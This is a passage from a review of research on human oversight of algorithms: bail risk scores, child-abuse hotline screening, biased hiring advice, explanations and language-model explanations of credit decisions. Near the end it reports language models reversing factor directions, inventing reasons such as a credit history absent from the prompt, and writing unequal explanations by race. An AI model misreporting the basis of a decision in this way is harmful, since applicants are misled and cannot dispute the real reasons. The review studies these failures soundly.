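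Defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. People just on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike, so the recommendation probably changed the judges' decisions. Still, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

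Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants covered by the policy with others it did not cover, before and after it began. They found no change in overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders and no robust evidence of a fall in reoffending, which was the outcome that mattered. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gain in public safety.

Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who had high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of crime. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but would have raised it by 15 if judges had complied fully.

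These overrides are not necessarily mistakes. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he is less to blame than a 40-year-old. In the 2024 paper's simulations, strictly following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. We cannot tell from predictive accuracy whether that would be better.

Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score, which is harder to defend. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, but there was no evidence of a statewide increase. This resembles what public administration scholars Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, or following an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype. The Virginia records can't show that stereotypes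 were the cause, because judges may have responded to facts about the defendants that the researchers didn't have.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge sets bail that a defendant cannot pay, although an algorithm recommended releasing him. We cannot tell whether the judge's decision was better than the algorithm's recommendation, because we don't observe what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since the decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Comparing him with released defendants who had the same score can mislead, because the judge may have had a good reason to treat him differently.

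A randomised trial can avoid part of the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from one in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of the cases, and in every case decided whether to release the person without payment or set cash bail.

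Suppose, for example, that each half contains 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge releases 700, of whom 140 commit a crime and 560 do not. With the score, she also releases 700, but 120 commit a crime and 580 do not, so wrongful releases fall by 20.

Let N be the number of people in each half who would commit no crime if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves. The judge set bail unnecessarily for N − 560 people without the score and N − 580 with it. Unnecessary bail therefore also fell by 20, whatever N is.

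In the real trial, the score produced no significant improvement on any of the three outcomes. Its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Because the PSA never decided a case, Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how it would have performed by itself, but they still found that it would have imposed considerably more unnecessary cash bail. They also tested a language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge. Models have improved a great deal since that 2024 paper, and the test did not cover a judge using a model for advice.

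In a newer trial in four Utah counties, by contrast, judges who saw the PSA's recommendation were less severe. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases that judges decided from written files, without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges set cash bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and in about 72% if they had.

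The more harm one thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts only what happens if the judge does not intervene. Two defendants may both be likely to commit a crime after release, but bail might prevent the first from doing so and make no difference to the second. A judge could sensibly override the recommendation for the second defendant even if the prediction about him was accurate.

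### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

Some judges may override the algorithm well and others badly, which an average would hide. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They measured pretrial misconduct, defined as a released defendant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of such misconduct, so leniency towards the young complicates the analysis less than it does in Virginia.

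A strict judge usually sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so the researchers couldn't observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, and among defendants with similar scores, some judges released nearly everyone while others released fewer. The researchers traced how misconduct changed as release rates rose, and used this to estimate what it would have been if judges had released everyone in the group.

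On this measure, 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race.

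Angelova and colleagues say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm. The results also depend on the assumption that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. They found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes other motives a less likely explanation.

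These findings can be reconciled with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including their severity, whereas Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm only to rank defendants and held the number of releases fixed. An algorithm can rank people well even if the threshold used with it sends too many of them to jail.

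Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this literature and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They see no evidence of overreliance and think this should ease fears of automation bias. I think this is only partly reassuring. Judges who often disregard a score are not deferring to it, but most of those in Angelova's city disregarded it in the wrong cases. The review also mainly covers American courts and fairly simple tools, which may be easier to ignore than a fluent written recommendation.

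### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the case becomes a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

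For some time the software miscalculated certain inputs, often recording zeros for things that had happened, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores workers had seen with the ones they should have seen. The fault provided a rare natural experiment, because nobody could ethically have planted such errors in real abuse reports.

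Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, but about 30% of the others. They investigated families who belonged in the mandatory group about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right.

They had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the screen wrongly marked as mandatory, only somewhat less than the 66% they investigated among all cases marked mandatory. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

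The workers used the score when deciding which cases to investigate. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. This matters because a worker who never looked at the score would also appear to correct its mistakes.

This is almost the reverse of what the Nottingham mammography study found, where readers coped better with false alarms than with misses. One likely reason is that a call worker hears the allegation whatever the score, while a radiologist has to find the tumour herself. De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise that workers could still look up the family's correct records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The researchers leave open whether workers who learned to screen calls with the score would do as well.

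The fault was also particularly easy to correct, because the right information was in another part of the computer system. So this is weaker evidence about cases where the data are accurate but the prediction is wrong.

### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues originally reported that workers in the same county made an algorithm's results fairer. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

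| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers' decisions were clearly less unequal than the tool's would have been. But the racial gap in their decisions was almost the same before they had the tool, so they mostly prevented an increase and did little to reduce the existing inequality. Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating more children of both races, and a different threshold might have produced a different gap.

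The new data reversed the finding on accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it by about 4.5 percentage points, but in the new one the workers were more accurate by 2 points. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. The comparison is unreliable in any case, because an investigation can itself lead to the foster placement that the tool is supposed to predict.

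### A trial that counted injuries

The best evidence that officials can work well with an algorithm comes from a randomised trial in another American county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 reports to child protective services. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to choose which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score that predicted removal to foster care, and they looked at it in at least 73% of those decisions.

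Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which largely avoids the selective labels problem because hospitals record an injured child whether or not a social worker has visited the family. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

The teams did not simply send investigators to the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other details, such as who was living in the home and what had changed since earlier reports. The paper suggests that workers considered where a visit would help, which is different from where the risk is highest. Imai and colleagues make the same distinction about bail.

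Disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Unlike the fall in injuries, this estimate relies on modelling, because the algorithm never decided a family's case on its own.

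Laboratory results on human review are often less favourable. In many experiments on criminal risk, members of the public read a short description containing the same facts given to the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which an algorithm's advice improved people's predictions, but they were still worse than the algorithm's. This is unsurprising, because people with no extra information can add little except a different way of weighing the same facts.

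The social workers had experience, the caller's account, the family's records and colleagues to argue with, and they could easily treat the algorithm's number as one item among several. Any of these may explain why they did well, but neither study varied them separately. Extra information is not enough by itself, since the bail judges in Angelova's study also had some and most used it badly. The Dane County trial is a poor guide to such differences because, as Grimon and Mills note, it evaluated only one judge.

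### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Reviewers find discrimination especially hard to correct one case at a time. In an experiment described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system, and some also took part in interviews and workshops.

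Human overseers were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy design team. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. So the advice had some influence on them, and they did not filter out the discriminatory part.

An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who pays little attention to recommendations will follow good and bad ones about equally often. Such a person does not safeguard against discrimination, and their own biases can still affect the decision.

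Even an attentive recruiter looking at one pair of applications at a time might have missed the bias. If a system recommends a man over a woman with similar qualifications, there may be an innocent explanation. The bias becomes visible only when someone, such as an auditor, compares many recommendations.

### What an override rate can show

How often staff overrule a system doesn't alone show whether human oversight works, though deployers sometimes cite the rate as proof that it does, and critics sometimes cite a low rate as proof that it doesn't. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and 200 are wrong. A perfect reviewer changes those 200, an override rate of 2%. A reviewer who changes 200 decisions at random has the same override rate, but on average she corrects 4 mistakes and makes 196 right decisions wrong, leaving 392 mistakes.

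A low override rate may mean that the system is accurate, that reviewers defer to it, or that they have no time to look. A high rate is just as ambiguous. In Angelova's study, for example, judges overrode about 18% of recommendations overall, but they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, a difference that the overall rate hides.

Much of the agreement would have happened without the advice, as with the Spanish family doctors and their live assistant. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 24.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and in 30.1% when the judge had not, so showing it increased agreement by only about 6 percentage points.

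Pressure also affects how often officials override an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm had not become more accurate before the vote, but a judge who releases someone against its recommendation has more to fear when a rival can use the case in a campaign.

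A recommendation to release may likewise protect a judge from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without explicit recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the advice changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. In Allegheny County, the procedure itself added a burden, since closing a mandatory case required a supervisor's approval.

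To find out why an override rate is low, a deployer could have a second reviewer decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output, and record how long the original reviewers spent on theirs. If the second reviewer's decisions also match nearly every output, the system may be good, though the reviewer and the system could be making the same mistakes. If her decisions often differ from the output, and the original reviewers spent forty seconds on each file, lack of time is the more likely explanation.

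## Do explanations help people find a model's errors?

A reviewer with forty seconds per file cannot redo the model's work, so she needs a quicker way to tell when its output is wrong. Many developers and regulators hope that explanations will give her one. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

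### Checking an answer and finding one

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check the model's answer. Suppose someone has to say which of four exits leads out of a large maze, and a model suggests the second. With only that suggestion, she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the model also draws its path, she can trace it, and if it crosses a wall, she knows not to rely on it.

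Say that solving a maze takes her ten minutes, tracing a path takes one, and the model is right 80% of the time. If she traces every path and solves only the mazes where the path fails, each maze takes her an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes. If checking takes c minutes, redoing the task takes r, and the model is right in a share a of cases, checking first saves time only if c < a·r, which in this example means less than eight minutes.

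She also becomes more accurate. If she solves 83% of mazes correctly on her own, she now gets about 97% right: the 80% that the model solved plus 83% of the remaining 20%. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either would alone. This calculation assumes that her check never misleads her and that the model's mistakes fall on mazes of ordinary difficulty.

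Suppose a chest X-ray shows a cloudy patch in one lung. The model diagnoses pneumonia, and a heat map shows that the patch influenced the diagnosis most, but the patient has heart failure and the patch is fluid. The map marks the region any doctor would look at, but it does not show what the patch is. To find that out, the doctor has to read the X-ray and the rest of the file, which was her task to begin with. Because the map looks sensible, it may also have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

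The same kind of explanation can help people check a model's answer to one question but not to another. In an example from Fok and Weld, a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. In another, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review goes on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to finish it to discover that the model is wrong.

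Checking is even harder when the model predicts what someone will do. Nothing in a defendant's file can show for certain whether he will miss his court date, so no explanation can let a judge verify the prediction. An explanation might still help her notice an incorrect input, like those that produced faulty risk scores in Allegheny County.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, they judge that the explanation did not let people verify the answer. None of these 24 clearly produced complementary performance, although three are ambiguous because showing the model's confidence worked without an explanation. The other five had checkable explanations, and all of them produced complementary performance. This pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory well, but they sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, so it is weaker support than a successful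 prediction would be.

### Mazes of different sizes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, made predictions in advance, reasoning that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the chance of a mistake. They ran five experiments, with 731 online participants in total, who solved mazes with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

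In the first experiment, drawing the path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no difference on small and medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too, so the theory did not correctly predict the maze size at which the benefit would begin.

The researchers then replaced the drawn line with written directions such as "left, up, right". The directions described the same path, but participants had to follow them through the maze step by step, and they overrelied on the AI about as much as people who got no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. Software that can mark its own mistakes so reliably could simply correct them, so this result is better evidence of how people respond to obvious errors than of what designers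 can build.

In an experiment with 114 people, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Reviewers in hospitals and welfare offices have other reasons to be careful, but the result suggests that a deployer can influence overreliance through workload and incentives as well as interface design.

Some of what researchers count as overreliance is sensible. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with a model that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the model, she has made a good choice even when the model turns out to be wrong. Her reliance is harder to defend if she could easily have caught the mistake.

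### Heat maps in medicine

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most important medical test so far, an experiment with 457 clinicians. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without a model and six with one. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

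| | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without a model |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or prevented more than half of the loss. The estimated benefit was not much larger than the 1.5 points the maps added when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they helped most when clinicians needed them.

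This is more discouraging than the case of the cloudy patch, because these maps often did contain a clue. According to Malcom and Smith, one biased model rated anyone aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, and the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician who noticed this would have had good reason to distrust the model, but she would have needed to understand what the map showed. She would still have had to make the diagnosis herself, since a patient of 85 may well have pneumonia anyway.

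A smaller study had a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans on their own, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but the further rise to 88.5% with the heat map was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that includes this study, rated only eight of the papers it covered, or about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight found that people understood and trusted counterfactual images more than two other kinds of explanation, though more trust helps a reviewer only if the model is reliable.

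Some studies are more favourable. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* examined how laypeople understand radiology reports. When readers and the model had both been wrong, readers moved towards the right answer after seeing the model's explanation. The researchers think the explanations led people to reflect on their own judgements. An explanation may therefore be useful even if it fails to justify the model's answer, perhaps by drawing attention to something the reader had overlooked.

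Other positive results do not show whether explanations help people find errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases in which the model's advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the model would make them more accurate.

Recent reviews have not changed the overall conclusion. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, conclude that people defer to a model more as its output becomes harder to check. They also find that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, still use the experiment with 457 clinicians as their evidence on explanations. Neither paper adds a new experiment,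 so the two are stronger evidence that the older findings remain influential than that those findings are correct.

### Explanations that persuade and models that hide nothing

If a model is much more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the model. To rule this out, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test.

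People classified 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own, and the model got 84%. When people saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, they reached 89%, better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. When the software also highlighted the words behind the recommendation, they reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when one of the researchers wrote them.

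This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 points when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they may have learned to rely on the model less.

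A simple model that people can read in full might be safer than a complicated one with explanations added afterwards. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others saw the same prediction and the model's formula, which multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results.

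The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked for ordinary apartments but priced one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not, even though the cause of the mistake was on their screens. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's prices but no better at deciding when to follow them.

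The researchers suspected that the formula had given people too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out the apartment's unusual layout, and seeing the formula put them at almost no disadvantage. A deployer could similarly flag cases that look unlike the training data, so that reviewers know which ones deserve a closer look.

### Making people think first

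Another approach is to change when or how people see the advice. Designers call these measures cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forms, including one in which people decided before seeing the recommendation and one in which they had to wait for it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. To cut the carbohydrates in each meal, they chose an ingredient to replace and then a substitute for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace for 75% of the meals. The table shows how well people did on the first choice.

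| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing made them more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Forcing could still be worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

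The evidence on deciding first is mixed. It made almost no difference to the six radiologists in Milan. In the third apartment experiment, people gave their own estimates before they learned about the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. But the third experiment also had a shorter training phase and showed the apartments in a different order, so the early estimates may not fully explain the improvement. Some medical educators are already adopting the idea. Liu and colleagues describe a supervision method in which trainees must state their own reasoning before they review the AI's recommendation.

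A reviewer who decides before seeing the model's answer has already done the whole task, so the model saves her no time even when it is right. A hospital that bought the model to get through more scans is unlikely to accept this for every scan, though it might for the riskiest ones.

The evidence that people dislike forcing designs is less clear than later papers suggest. When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the forcing designs an average of 3.62 and the ordinary explanations 3.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The people who liked and trusted their system most also tended to do worst when it was wrong. A deployer that chooses a design by asking staff which they prefer may therefore choose the less safe one.

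Buçinca and colleagues also compared the benefits for people with high and low "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient. Getting both the ingredient and its substitute right was much harder. On that harder task, those who enjoy thinking improved from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, a change that could have been due to chance. If this holds for professionals, forcing would do least for the reviewers who are already most inclined to take shortcuts.

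### Showing how sure the model is

A reviewer can use a model's confidence to choose which answers to check, though it doesn't help her check them. In each of Bansal's two sets of reviews, the model misclassified 8 of the 50 texts, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 on which it was least confident. A reviewer could have caught nearly all of the mistakes by carefully reading only those 25.

She would have had no warning about the eighth. Confidence figures can also be misleading, and the researchers had to correct this model's figures before anyone saw them. A model that has learned a false pattern, such as that nearly everyone over 80 has pneumonia, may report just as much confidence when the pattern fails.

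Bansal's experiment also cannot show how much the confidence figures helped, because everyone who got recommendations saw the figures. Better evidence comes from the trial in which a traffic light, shown with a benchmark score, improved physicians' results.

A reviewer who knows that an answer is doubtful still has to find the right one. Bansal and colleagues tried a design that gave reasons for the model's top answer when the model was confident, and for its top two answers when it was not. People agreed less with the doubtful recommendations, as intended, but they were no more accurate overall. A more drastic option is to withhold some recommendations. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work in which this reduced automation bias, though the reviewer then has to judge those cases without the model's help.

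### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that decision software should often give people evidence without recommending a decision. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller thinks most decision software resembles Bluster and should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. This removes the risk that people will blindly follow a recommendation. It also lets them ask about the option they find most likely, which fits how experts tend to work.

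When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But the audience did not have forty files to get through, and people with that workload might choose differently.

One way to build such a system is to calculate the weight of evidence. In its usual form, this is the logarithm of P(e | h) / P(e | not h), where the ratio compares how likely a finding e is if a hypothesis h is true with how likely it is if h is false. Suppose 60% of melanomas but only 20% of other skin lesions have an irregular border. The ratio is 3, so the logarithm is positive and an irregular border counts in favour of melanoma. If 10% of melanomas and 40% of other lesions have an even colour, the ratio is 1/4, so an even colour counts against melanoma. If the two findings are independent among melanomas and among other lesions, their ratios multiply to 3/4, and together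 they count slightly against melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a web tool that shows positive and negative evidence of this kind for different skin cancer diagnoses.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach in experiments. Participants who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than those who got a recommendation, or an explanation without one. They were slightly more likely to disregard the AI when it was right. This result is better than that of cognitive forcing because overall accuracy rose. The experiments also went further than Bansal's test of reasons for two answers, which kept the recommendation on the screen and did not improve accuracy.

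Evaluative AI has no special protection against a biased model, because its evidence comes from the same training data. A system trained on skewed records could list low bone density as evidence for pneumonia. A doctor might reject that error more easily in a list than as a highlighted area on an X-ray, but only if she read the list. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a recommendation because it is easier. Miller himself recommends evaluative AI mainly for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. A team planning one patient's cancer treatment may have that time, but a radiologist reading a day's screening mammograms probably does not.

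## What changes when the explanation is a conversation with a language model?

Miller's ideal adviser, Prudence, responds to whatever option a person raises, which a heat map can't do. A conversational interface comes closer because it answers users' questions about a model's output. A loan officer could use one to examine a score, and a refused applicant could ask, "Would I have been approved with a smaller loan?"

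How far the applicant can trust the reply depends on what produces it, though the chat window may look the same in every case. The software may translate her question into a calculation and run it on the bank's model. A language model may instead write an answer based on some information about the bank's model. Or the language model may be explaining a refusal that it recommended itself.

### Turning the question into a calculation

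*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system in which a language model translates a typed question into commands in a small programming language. For the applicant's question, the commands would select her record, lower the loan amount and get a new prediction from the bank's model. The software then puts the result into a prewritten template. Because the language model only translates the question, it cannot make up the prediction.

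The software can still misinterpret her request. "Smaller" doesn't specify an amount, so it might take 10% off the loan when she meant half. The best translator produced exactly the right commands for 63.5% of 200 test questions about German Credit. This fell to 44.6% for questions that combined commands in ways its training examples did not. TalkToModel allows only valid commands, so it still answers a question it has misinterpreted, and the answer may be correct for a different question. Its replies repeat the conditions it used, so an attentive user may notice the mistake. The translators were small by today's standards, and current models would presumably make fewer mistakes.

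Slack and colleagues also had 45 healthcare workers answer ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a conventional dashboard. With unanswered questions counted as wrong, the workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Among all participants, including 13 people trained in machine learning, the median answer took 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

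This is good evidence that dialogue makes facts about a model easier to find. But nobody had to judge whether a prediction was right. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age to one patient's prediction. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several steps to answer, and a better-designed dashboard might have prevented some of those mistakes.

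### Letting a language model write the answer

Suppose the bank instead gives a language model the woman's application, her estimated risk and a feature attribution, but nobody has calculated her risk with a smaller loan. The language model might still reply that she asked for more than most successful applicants, so a smaller loan would have helped. This plausible answer could have misled the German Credit applicant whom Freiesleben and colleagues' decision tree would have approved for a slightly larger loan. The attribution can't settle the question, because it measures how much the loan amount contributed to the existing estimate, not what the estimate would be for a different amount.

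Language models can also misreport the attribution itself. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. Each model received the person's details and the three most influential factors according to SHAP, a widely used attribution method. On German Credit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether a factor had helped or hurt the applicant 98% of the time, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4.1 and 60.5% for GPT-4o mini.

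Across the datasets, 86% of these mistakes presented something in the person's favour as a reason against them. For example, having no checking account improved applicants' scores, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. It seems to have followed common beliefs about lending rather than the figures it was given. When all three main factors favoured the person, some models made up a reason for the decision. Two Mistral models described students' strengths as risks, and sometimes told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past.

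An applicant who believes such a letter may spend her appeal disputing something that never counted against her. In the United States, the lender could also be breaking the rules on credit refusals. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official interpretation of those rules, under which the reasons given must "relate only to those factors actually scored".

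Even a mostly accurate model can give some people less useful information than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote explanations of rejected law school applications, and 38% of those for non-white applicants included a statement that race or gender had played no role, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. The explanations were limited to 250 words, so these reassurances left less room for other information. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less influential features when the researchers gave the model the applicant's race, and 28.0% when they withheld it.

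Careful instructions don't reliably stop a language model from saying that a factor helped an applicant when it hurt, or the reverse. In a credit case that Pratama and Tseng (2026) audited for *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a small language model received four factors and reversed the direction of three, even though the prompt tightly restricted what it should write. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but checking the text after the model writes it, as they advise, makes sense. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes software that does this by extracting the claims from a draft, comparing them with the attribution table and sending corrections back to the language model. This can catch a reversed factor, but the table doesn't show whether a smaller loan would have been approved. To answer that, the software has to run the bank's model.

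### When a model explains its own advice

If the language model itself recommended the refusal, there may be no attribution table to compare its explanation with. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models deciding mortgage applications, one model cited applicants' credit history although the prompt contained no credit information. Others relied more on the category "Other", which gives an applicant nothing to check or dispute.

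*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation unsound if it cites factors that did not influence the answer, and incomplete if it omits factors that did. The explanation that cites the invented credit history is unsound, and an applicant could expose it by asking to see what the model received. An incomplete explanation is harder to catch because every sentence in it may be true.

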